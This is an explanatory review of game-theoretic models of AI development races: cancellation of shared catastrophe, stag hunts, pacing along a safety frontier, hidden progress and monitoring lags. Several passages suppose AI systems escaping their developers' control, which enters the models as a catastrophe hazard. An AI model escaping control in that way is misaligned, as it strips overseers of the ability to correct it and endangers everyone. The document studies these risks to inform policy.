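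Research that measures danger may avoid the offset. Suppose that in the example with E = 2, developers believe their systems are half as dangerous as they really are. They will choose a level of performance at which they think the chance of disaster is 20 percent, when it is really 40 percent. If a better test shows them the true figure, they will reduce performance until the chance is 20 percent. If they had instead overestimated the danger, the same test would lead them to increase performance.

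## When the catastrophe falls on everyone

An AI disaster could ruin every developer, including those that played no part in it. A developer that expects a rival to launch a dangerous system anyway cannot escape such a *shared catastrophe* by holding back, even though the prospect of one seems to give every developer a reason to slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that when developers expect this of their rivals, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race.

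### How the loss cancels out

Suppose that two developers are each able to launch AGI, and that the launch has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster whoever goes first. If it goes well, the developer that launched gets 10 and the other gets 1. If it goes badly, each of them loses D, which is 1,000. The expected payoffs are:

launching first = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −192

letting the rival launch = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −199.2

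Launching is better by 7.2. If D were a million, both payoffs would be close to −200,000, but the difference would still be 7.2, because the same expected loss is subtracted from both. Tan calls this the *cancellation effect*. Both developers are therefore preparing to launch, although each would be far better off with the 0 it would get if nobody launched.

In general, let π be the chance that the launch is safe, V the total prize, S the loser's share of it and I the cost of launching. Then

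launching first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival launch = SπV − (1 − π)D

The difference is (1 − 2S)πV − I, which does not contain D.

The *suicide region* is the range of prizes for which a developer would rather launch than let its rival launch, even though it expects to lose by launching. In the example, where launching costs nothing, the developer prefers to go first whenever the winner's prize is above 1, the loser's prize. But launching has a positive expected value only if the winner's prize is above 250, because 0.8 × 250 equals the expected loss of 200. The suicide region therefore runs from 1 to 250. If D doubles to 2,000, it runs from 1 to 500.

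Tan correctly concludes that a worse catastrophe enlarges the suicide region instead of deterring the race. Developers launch at any prize above 1, whatever D is. The region grows because a larger D makes more of those launches bad bets, not because developers launch in more cases.

Even a developer that launched only when it expected to gain would launch too readily, because it would ignore its rival's loss. In the example, the launch is worthwhile for the two developers combined only if the winner's prize is above 499. Harm to people outside the two companies would raise that figure.

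### The assumption that decides the matter

The loss cancels only if the chance of disaster is the same whether the developer launches or waits. Suppose instead that the developer has to skip some tests to be first, and that this raises the chance of disaster to 25 percent. Launching then gives

0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 1,000 = −242.5

Waiting still gives −199.2, so it is now better by 43.3. The two choices are equally good when going first adds about 0.7 percentage points to the risk. If D were 10,000, an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points would make waiting better. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal once a developer's haste adds even slightly to the danger.

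Tan defends the assumption by contrasting the race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, both countries survive if neither strikes first, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to wait. He argues that waiting in the AGI race doesn't change the likelihood of catastrophe, because the rival will launch AGI anyway.

But the rival might launch later. In Tan's model, more time for safety research makes a launch safer, yet he compares the two developers' launches as if they happened at the same moment. If waiting gave the rival enough time to reduce the risk from 20 to 19 percent, waiting would be worth −189.2 to the developer that waited, compared with −192 for launching now.

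The rival might also never launch. A developer that is 96 percent sure its rival will launch should still wait, because a 4 percent chance of avoiding any launch is worth more than the 7.2 it could gain by going first. With D at 10,000, it would have to be more than 99.6 percent sure before launching made sense. Tan's result therefore applies to a developer that is almost certain that waiting would not prevent a launch.

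Some developers believe that waiting would make matters worse. Suppose one of them puts the risk of catastrophe at 19 percent if it launches and 20 percent if its rival does. Launching is then better by 17.3 instead of 7.2, and by about 107 if D is 10,000. Most of the increase comes from what Tan calls the *saviour premium*, which is D multiplied by the difference between the two risks. The more such a developer fears catastrophe, the more it wants to launch first. Two rivals can both reason this way, although they cannot both be the safer one. Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

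### Warning shots, liability and shared prizes

Tan predicts that a *warning shot*, a serious AI accident that falls short of a global catastrophe, would not frighten developers into slowing down, though some people hope it would. His reason is that learning that a catastrophe would be worse than expected changes only D. If each developer trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, the accident could even speed up the race. He makes an exception for accidents bad enough to bring new rules that change what developers gain or lose by launching.

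This prediction is most convincing when an accident shows only how bad a disaster could be. An accident could also show that disasters are more likely than developers thought. If the shared risk in the example rose from 20 to 60 percent, the advantage of launching first would fall from 7.2 to 3.6. A developer that had to give up 5 to launch would then no longer have a reason to go first. And if the accident showed that haste was the cause, the loss from a disaster would no longer cancel out when a developer compared launching first with waiting.

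A penalty that only the launching developer pays does not cancel out. Tan suggests requiring developers to deposit money before a launch, which they would lose if they launched without an independent safety certificate. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so the penalty has to apply to the uncertified launch itself. He calculates that in a winner-take-all race between two developers, a liability of 2D would lead each developer to launch only when doing so was worthwhile for the two combined.

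No company or government could deposit 2D, twice the damage from a global catastrophe, as Tan accepts. But a much smaller penalty could stop a particular race. In the example, launching is only 7.2 better than waiting, so a deposit of 8 would be enough if the developer always lost it by launching. If the developer lost it only when its system proved unsafe, which would happen one time in five, the deposit would have to be just over 36. Preventing every harmful launch, however large the prize, would take the full 2D, which is 2,000 here. If coming first meant lasting dominance over all rivals, a developer might accept losing even a very large deposit.

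Tan's other remedy is a *windfall clause*, an agreement that the winner will share its gains. If the winner and the loser each get half, neither has a reason to go first. A smaller share for the loser works less well when the catastrophe is large. With a launch cost of 8, a 20 percent risk and D at 1,000, the loser would need 49 percent of the prize for the developers to launch only when it was worthwhile for both.

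### Two reasons to go too fast

In Gan's model, each developer's speed adds to the danger, so the loss does not cancel completely. With three equal developers, a catastrophe destroys what all three have at stake, and each bears only a third of the harm that its own speed does to the group. The other two-thirds, which falls on its rivals, is the hazard externality. Speed also helps a developer arrive earlier, which improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but the group gains nothing from this because one of the three will win the prize at any speed.

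The model covers a *takeoff period* that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Developers can slow down by using less of their computing power for capability research. Each month of delay gives safety research more time, which reduces the hazard that accumulates over the period. But it also lowers a developer's expected payoff by 0.25 percent through discounting and by about 2.5 percent through worse odds of winning.

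Because the developer feels only a third of the benefit of lower hazard, it accepts another month of delay only if that month removes at least

3 × (0.0025 + 0.025) = 0.0825

from the total hazard, which comes to about 1.39 at full speed. A common rule that slows all three equally leaves their odds unchanged and counts all the harm. Under such a rule, another month is worthwhile if it removes only 0.0025. The table shows the effect of each motive.

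| What a developer takes into account | Hazard a month of delay must remove | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contest and a third of the harm (racing) | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest and all the harm | 0.028 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, a third of the harm | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
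| No contest, all the harm (common rule) | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether one removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest while developers still ignore two-thirds of the harm lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33 percent, which leaves 39 percent of the gap attributable to the contest. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters this much because the two motives multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the harm gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including better odds of winning.

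#### What the numbers rest on

Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to. In the model, impatience and the hazard externality account for very little of this speed, so the contest accounts for the rest. If developers also raced this fast for another reason, such as thinking that the danger is small, the contest would account for less of the speed.

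If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when it is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second. The average is 44 percent, which makes the hazard externality the larger cause. If the chance is below about 12 percent, developers do not choose the assumed speed, however strong the contest is. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not cover a takeoff at full speed, which is presumably more dangerous, but they suggest that many researchers would reject the model's starting point.

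For the period to last 69 months, developers would also have to give up almost all capability research for more than five years. If the common rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

In this model, a single careful developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

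#### Open source and safety audits

Gan also finds that open source could slow developers to the same pace as a common rule would. In his ideal version, every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, so all of them work from the same knowledge and none can get ahead. This removes the contest. It also removes the hazard externality, because a developer's research now advances everyone's systems equally and the extra danger rises in the same proportion, so the developer can no longer keep the benefit of its speed while sharing the harm.

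In practice, open-source developers publish late and keep some findings to themselves, which restores part of the head start. Foreign competitors can also read what they publish. The hazard in Gan's model covers only systems that escape their developers' control, so it leaves out the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with published capability research.

Checking developers' safety work without limiting their speed has much less effect. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, takes this approach. In the model, this approach does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from speed. If audits led every developer to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, each would put the remaining 75 percent into capability research.

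Audits could also make safety research more productive. A 25 percent improvement would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept to the same speed. But they would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. Gan does not model how well auditors detect problems. He concludes that such an accord leaves the incentive to race intact.

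### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Opponents of an agreement to slow down often describe the AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which, whatever the other player does, each does better by racing, yet both would be better off if both held back. An agreement fails unless somebody enforces it, because each side gains by breaking it.

Others think the race is a *stag hunt*, named for two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. In the AI version, each developer wants to hold back if its rival does, but to race if its rival races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both developers prefer mutual restraint. Each will keep an agreement to hold back without the threat of punishment, as long as it is confident that the other will keep it too.

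*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, shows what determines which game two countries are playing when they race to build AGI. Each country either develops AI at a normal pace or accelerates by giving less attention to safety. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. Each has an even chance of winning if they move at the same speed, but a country that stays at the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with a lower probability, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger.

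If a country's rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating raises the country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller. For example, if A is 10, B is 1 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. The tables give one country's expected payoff.

With an added danger that costs each country 2:

| Own pace | Rival at normal pace | Rival accelerates |
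|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Accelerated | 6.2 | 3.5 |

With an added danger that costs each country 5:

| Own pace | Rival at normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.5 | −2.2 |
| Accelerated | 3.2 | 0.5 |

When the cost is 2, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and end up with 3.5 each instead of 5.5. When the cost is 5, a country whose rival keeps to the normal pace does better by doing the same, so the game is a stag hunt. Reducing the winner's advantage can have the same effect as increasing the danger. If the loser's prize rose from 1 to 5, the gain from accelerating would be only 1.5, and a cost of 2 would be enough to make the game a stag hunt.

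In both tables, accelerating is 2.7 better than the normal pace when the rival accelerates, because the country faces the danger either way. This is the cancellation effect again, but only in the right-hand column. Tan accepts that countries might cooperate before a race begins, but argues that once it is under way, each side should assume the other will accelerate. His disagreement with the RAND model is therefore mainly about what rivals will do. The developers in his example would also be playing a stag hunt if each could choose never to launch, since launching alone gives −192 and neither launching gives 0.

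A serious weakness of the RAND model is that both countries have to see the danger the same way. If one thinks the cost is 2 and the other thinks it is 5, the first will accelerate regardless. The second, knowing this, will accelerate too, although it would have preferred restraint. Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation depends on a shared assessment of the risks and on ways to verify what the other side is doing.

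Their model also assumes that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger created by the first, which may make racing look more attractive than it is. Suppose instead that the harm is 5 if one country accelerates and 9 if both do. A country with an accelerating rival would then get −3.5 by accelerating and −2.2 by keeping to the normal pace. There would be no dilemma, because each country would do better at the normal pace whatever its rival did.

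#### How likely does doom have to be?

The writer Hunter Ash has argued that fear of an AI catastrophe cannot hold back a race unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, replies that a much lower chance may be enough. Its model gives each side 0 if nobody builds superintelligence, W for winning with a safe system and −W for losing to a rival's safe system. If the winner loses control of its system, which happens with probability p, both sides lose D. Building while the other side holds back is worse than mutual restraint when

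(1 − p)W − pD < 0

which is the same as

p > W/(W + D)

Ash's limit of 50 percent is right if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the game becomes a stag hunt at any risk above 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. According to the essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more.

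One reader questioned whether doom is so much worse than winning is good. A leader who expects to die of old age might hope that superintelligence would let him live far longer, and so might value winning more than he fears doom. If winning were twice as good as doom is bad, restraint would be stable only at a risk above 67 percent. The author replied that most government decision-makers don't consider the prospect of longer lives, but conceded that the heads of AI companies might.

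The essay also points out that the harm from losing the race does not appear in the formula, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the more a side fears losing, the more it has to trust its rival before it holds back. Suppose that winning is worth 10, doom is worth -90 and the risk of doom is 20 percent. If losing the race is worth -10, a side should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. If losing is worth -50, the threshold rises to 71 percent. This need for trust is the strongest reply to the essay, because the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and others who doubt that a treaty could last think that a side could easily break out in secret and that losing would be disastrous. The author agrees that verification and assurance are the hard part.

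### When a pause serves self-interest

The RAND model compares a normal pace with a faster one. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two countries choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make it as safe as possible. The winner's system carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the winner raced and no risk if the winner paused. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe victory. A small number, σ, measures how uncertain the race is, and the larger it is, the less a lead affects who wins.

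For two equally capable countries, a mutual pause is stable if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × 0.5 − 1

where W is again the winner's advantage. A country should pause even if its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85 × W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × 0.5 − 1

These formulas give the following thresholds:

| Conditions | Cost at which a mutual pause is stable | Cost at which pausing is best even if the rival races |
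|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertain race (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Under the conditions in the top row, countries race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. At ratios between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which the paper calls *safe harmony*. A smaller winner's advantage or a less predictable race makes a pause easier to sustain.

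Unequal countries can make opposite choices. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. In a winner-take-all race with σ at 0.1, the leader pauses even if the laggard races, because it is likely to win anyway and wants to win safely. The laggard races because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. The paper calls this outcome *subversion*.

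The model's most doubtful assumption is that a country that pauses can still win. In a race between equals with σ at 0.1, a paused country beats a racing rival 18 percent of the time, and its victory is completely safe, so pausing replaces some dangerous victories with safe ones. If a pause meant certain defeat, the risk of catastrophe against a racing rival would be 15 percent whether the country paused or raced, so racing would always be its best reply. A mutual pause could still be stable, but safe harmony would disappear.

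The 15 percent risk is the paper's own estimate, based on surveys of researchers whose answers vary widely. The paper argues that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. In its model, such a change in perception could make a pause possible. But a government can set up a safety institute and still believe that losing the race would be worse than running the risk, so this evidence does not show how close any country is to the threshold.

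#### Can a country influence its rival?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object to the view that a country serves its own interests by racing. They represent that view as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Only the order of these numbers matters. If racing alone adds enough danger to lower its payoff below 3, the game becomes a stag hunt.

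Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect so much added danger. Rapid development leaves less time to make AGI safe, and the winner might use it to dominate everyone else. Racing could also start a war, because a country that expects its rival to gain decisive power from AGI has a reason to attack before that happens. A country can avoid some of this risk by not appearing to seek dominance, so the danger of war does not cancel out as the danger of a rival's unsafe launch does. They also doubt that reaching AGI first would let a country dominate the others. If it would not, the winner's advantage is smaller and there is less reason to race.

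Supporters of racing can reply that safety research depends on advanced systems, so slowing down would also slow safety work, and racing would add less danger than it seems. A harder objection is that the rival may race whatever one does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but consider such certainty implausible. A country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same, while offers of cooperation and carefully designed deterrence might persuade the rival to hold back. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, although the US government, in an official plan published that July, already called it imperative to win one.

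## Racing and pacing when rivals can watch each other

Most of the models so far let a developer choose its speed or its precautions once. Real developers can slow down, see whether their rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't. A developer can therefore influence its rivals by making its own speed depend on theirs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when this is enough to make two profit-seeking firms hold back without government intervention.

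### A race against a moving frontier

Each firm in the model chooses how fast its capability grows. The *safety frontier* (the paper calls it the safety threshold) is the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle without added risk. It advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A firm moving at the maximum speed of 1 therefore eventually passes it.

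The hazard depends only on D, the distance between the leading firm's capability and the safety frontier:

hazard = 0 if D is zero or less

hazard = λ₀ + φ(D) if D is above zero

Here λ₀ is a jump in danger at the frontier, and φ(D) is extra danger that may grow with the distance D. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because systems above the frontier remain dangerous until safety catches up.

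Before a disaster, each firm earns

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

so α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r.

Suppose that α is 0.6, β is 0.4, g is 0.5 and r is 0.3, with time in years, and that the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the frontier. Two equal firms start on the frontier. If both pace, meaning that they advance at the frontier's own speed, their profits grow by 0.1 a year with no danger. If both race, their profits grow by 0.2 a year but they face the hazard. In multiples of current yearly profit, these choices are worth:

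both pace = 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5

both race = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.1 + λ)

Racing is worth 6.7 at a hazard of 0.05 and 3.3 at a hazard of 0.2, so the pair does better by racing in the first case and by pacing in the second. This comparison assumes that both firms make the same choice. Each firm controls only its own speed, so the comparison is not by itself the condition for an equilibrium.

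### When each strategy is an equilibrium

A firm that follows the *racing* strategy goes at full speed in every situation. A firm that follows the *pacing* strategy adjusts to its position:

- If it is behind, it races until it catches up.
- If the firms are level and below the safety frontier, it races up to the frontier and then moves along it.
- If they are level and slightly above the frontier, it pauses until safety catches up. If they are too far above, it races.
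- If it is ahead, it chooses the best moment to stop and wait for its rival.

In the example with a hazard of 0.2, "too far" means more than about 0.8 units of capability above the frontier. Beyond that point, the firms would rather race than wait more than 1.6 years for safety, with no growth and continuing danger.

Both strategies depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the current safety frontier. Economists call a pair of such strategies a *Markov perfect equilibrium* if it is a Nash equilibrium from every position the race could reach. The model has three regions:

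- If λ < (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ > (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When the hazard grows with distance, λ in these conditions stands for the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing from the frontier the same value.

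The cutoffs in the example are 0.1 and 0.3. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing (0.5 × 0.2). The upper cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets by racing instead of pacing when its rival races (0.5 × 0.6). Between the cutoffs, racing leaves the pair worse off than pacing, but it is still each firm's best reply to a racing rival.

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria | Chance of disaster within ten years if both race |
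|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only | 39% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 5 | Racing and pacing | 86% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 5 | Pacing only | 98% |

At a hazard of 0.05, no threat can keep the firms on the frontier, because either firm can get at least 6.7 by racing, whatever the other does. At 0.2, they are in a stag hunt, like some of the countries in the previous section. At 0.4, a leader on the frontier would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did.

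Risk compensation can therefore be more than complete here too, so that a safety improvement raises the overall risk. When the hazard above the frontier is 0.4, firms pace and run no risk. If a new technique reduced it to 0.05, they would race, accepting a hazard that is low only relative to the profits at stake.

Firms can also base their choices on past behavior, with each pacing as long as both have always paced and racing forever once either has raced. Below the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing if and only if both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. But firms that cooperate for profit may still take risks. When the hazard is 0.2 in the example, both firms can profit more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

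### Why a leader may wait for a follower

In this model, a follower below the safety frontier adds no danger. If the leader is on the frontier, it can slow to the frontier's speed and let the follower race until it catches up. The leader loses its lead, but both can then pace safely.

Suppose that the hazard is 0.2 and the leader is 0.1 units ahead, which is about five weeks of development at full speed. The follower needs about ten weeks to catch up, because the leader is still moving along the frontier. The leader's choices are worth the following multiples of its current profit:

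| What the leader does | What the follower does after catching up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing | Never catches up | 3.33 |
| Waits | Paces | 4.81 |
| Waits | Keeps racing | 3.27 |

The leader gains a great deal by waiting for the follower to catch up if the follower then paces, but loses slightly if the follower keeps racing. Slowing down therefore makes sense only if the leader expects the follower to pace. The follower has a reason to hurry while it is behind, because the longer it takes to catch up, the less attractive it is for the leader to wait.

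When the leader is far ahead, waiting for the follower to catch up takes too long to be worthwhile. In the example, a leader more than about 1.4 units ahead would keep racing, because the follower would need over 2.7 years to draw level. At a hazard of 0.4, the leader would wait no matter how large its lead was.

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a small lead was dangerous because the leader had to cut its precautions to stay in front. Here a small lead is easy to give up, so a close race can be easier to slow down. The results differ because the race in the 2013 model ends with a single winner, while the firms here all keep earning profits.

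### What faster safety progress changes

If the safety frontier advanced at 0.75 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.05 and 0.15. At a hazard of 0.2, racing would no longer be an equilibrium. Firms that pace could grow faster, so they would gain less by racing instead.

With a constant hazard, fast enough safety progress always rules out the racing equilibrium, but this result depends on danger jumping suddenly at the frontier. If danger starts at zero and rises by κ for each unit of distance, racing can still be an equilibrium at any safety speed below the maximum. With the same profits and discount rate, racing is an equilibrium when κ is at most about 0.35 if safety moves at half the maximum speed. As safety approaches the maximum speed, this limit falls towards 0.06 but no further. Near that speed, a racing firm gains very little ground on a pacing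 one, but it also pulls away from the frontier so slowly that its danger hardly grows.

Making safe development faster is valuable even if developers still race. When κ is 0.05 and the frontier is at half speed, pacing is not an equilibrium, and racing brings a 71 percent chance of disaster within ten years. At the same κ, moving the frontier to 99 percent of full speed makes pacing an equilibrium too, and cuts the ten-year chance of disaster under racing to about 2.5 percent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that research that moves the frontier favours pacing, while research that makes systems above it less dangerous favours racing.

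Patience also favours pacing when the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the high hazards late in a race. If the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the cutoffs.

### Hidden progress

A firm can respond to its rival's speed only if it can see how fast the rival is moving. In an extension of the model, each firm keeps every system in-house for a fixed time L before releasing it. The system becomes visible, earns profits and creates danger only after release. A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival reacts.

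At a hazard of 0.2 in the example, pacing is worth 5. A firm that secretly raced would get 4.0 if the lag were one year and 5.1 if it were three years. Pacing therefore survives only if the lag is below about 2.9 years. With a lag of that length, the cheat's lead would make its profits about 78 percent higher than if its rival were level with it. The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard:

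| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None |
| 0.12 | 6 months |
| 0.2 | 2.9 years |
| 0.25 | 5.5 years |
| 0.3 or more | Any |

Firms may therefore benefit from committing to show rivals their unreleased progress. One way is to let an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track work inside the company. This would matter most where the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. But information alone does not guarantee restraint. At least when the hazard is moderate, racing remains an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

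The extension treats unreleased systems as harmless. If they could cause a disaster during testing or internal use, secret racing would be riskier for the firm that tried it, so pacing could survive longer lags. Secret racing would also be more dangerous for everyone else, who would not know that they needed to respond.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause between two governments, which are in a prisoner's dilemma unless they can monitor each other. For instance, a country might get 10 from an advance that its rival does not answer, 6 from a mutual pause and 2 from a contested race. It would then keep to the pause only if the chance of timely detection were at least 50 percent:

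(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5

Monitoring would also be worth at most 4 to it, the difference in value between a pause and a race. A finding that comes after the rival has broken out is useless, so an agreement needs inspections that are quick as well as accurate.

### When stopping is permanent

Pausing in these models is reversible. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by contrast, two firms develop at full speed until each stops for good. The only danger is transition risk, which comes from new development, so it ends once both have stopped, while the firms keep earning profits from what they have built.

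A firm level with its rival compares the hazard with the extra profit growth it would get by continuing while its rival stood still. The *ceiling* is the point where the hazard equals this extra growth. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the ceiling, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone.

In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and doubles about every 1.7 years. Progress raises the value of a firm's market at a rate of 0.3 a year, and taking customers from a level rival adds another 0.5. The ceiling on the hazard is therefore 0.8 a year, which the firms reach after about 3.5 years. The chance that a disaster has happened by then is 78 percent.

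If both firms advance together, however, neither takes customers from the other. They would do best to stop together after about one year, when the hazard reaches 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 22 percent. Perfect information thus ends the race, but possibly much later than the firms would like.

Even this ceiling depends on the danger ending when development stops. If existing technology stays dangerous, a firm compares its profit growth with how fast the hazard is rising, relative to the hazard and discount rate:

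stop when profit growth ≤ (rate of increase of hazard)/(discount rate + hazard)

In the example, the right side can never exceed 0.4, while the profit growth of a firm that is level with its rival is 0.8, so the firms would never reach a ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh describe such firms as having nothing left to lose, because they already face severe danger and have little future profit to protect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a pause can eventually remove the danger because safety knowledge catches up.

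#### Slow news and wars of attrition

There may also be a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. In one example, the hazard is 1 a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. In present value, each firm gets ten times its current yearly profit if both stop at once, but only about 1.2 times if both race forever. Even so, endless racing is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, because a firm that stopped alone would lose ground for so long that it would do better to race.

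With faster news, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first. The firm that stops second gains a lead before it learns that the other has stopped. Economists call this a *war of attrition*, a contest in which each side tries to outlast the other even though continuing harms both. When news travels quickly, the lead is small and the firms have little reason to hold out for long.

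Getting news about a rival sooner can be harmful when firms doubt that the rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that each firm is "crazy" and will never stop. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks its rival has only about an 8 percent chance of being rational. If news takes four years to arrive on average, two rational firms can still stop together at an agreed time. If it takes one year, they can't, because each would rather keep racing until it sees proof that the other has stopped, so both race until disaster. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping becomes possible again, because the first firm to stop can expect a rational rival to follow soon.

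The firms can cooperate with so little trust only because racing is nearly suicidal at a hazard rate of 1 a year. The example is still a reason for caution about partial transparency. If inspections are fast enough to reward a firm for waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, but too slow to reward it for stopping first, they could break an agreement that depended on both firms stopping at the same time.

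### Waiting to learn

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper about rival states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give another reason to wait: a state may learn to use a technology safely. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Both states' knowledge grows by chance, and a state that reaches the highest level can deploy safely. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers the loser's payoff by e, the states' enmity, which is less than 1.

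The value of waiting depends on whether a state still has a chance to catch up. Suppose a laggard could deploy now with a 40 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of disaster and a 50 percent chance of losing. If waiting meant certain defeat, deploying would be worthwhile when

0.1 + 0.5 × e < e

which means at any enmity above 0.2. If waiting gave it an even chance of winning safely later, it would wait at any level of enmity, because it would be no more likely to lose and could avoid the disaster.

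In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and a state has a 25 percent chance of reaching the next level of knowledge in each period. If the most powerful version's risk of disaster is below about 17 percent, both states deploy it without waiting. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can wait. Above 20 percent, both can wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy the weaker version. These are the safest equilibria, and the states may not reach them.

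*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard holds back until it catches up if enmity is moderate or its technology is poor. If enmity is high and its technology is nearly as good as the leader's, the laggard gambles by deploying early, and the shared risk falls once it has caught up. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms use the same safety knowledge, so a follower is harmless until it reaches the frontier. A real follower may know less about safety and run into danger at a lower level of capability, which is a serious problem for the idea that a leader can safely wait. The leader could reduce that risk by sharing its safety knowledge, although Stafford and colleagues warn that a small improvement in safety may persuade a cautious rival to deploy. *The IAEA Solution* describes a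 different exchange, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

### Two firms, a fixed pace of safety and profit alone

Frontier AI has more than two developers. The argument for a ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms that can see each other perfectly, because each time a firm stops, the others have one fewer to wait for. But trusting several rivals is harder than trusting one. If a developer thinks that each of its four rivals is 90 percent likely to respond to restraint, and that their responses are independent, it should put the chance that all four respond at only 66 percent. A developer far behind the leaders matters less at first, but it could upset an agreement later by racing past the safety frontier.

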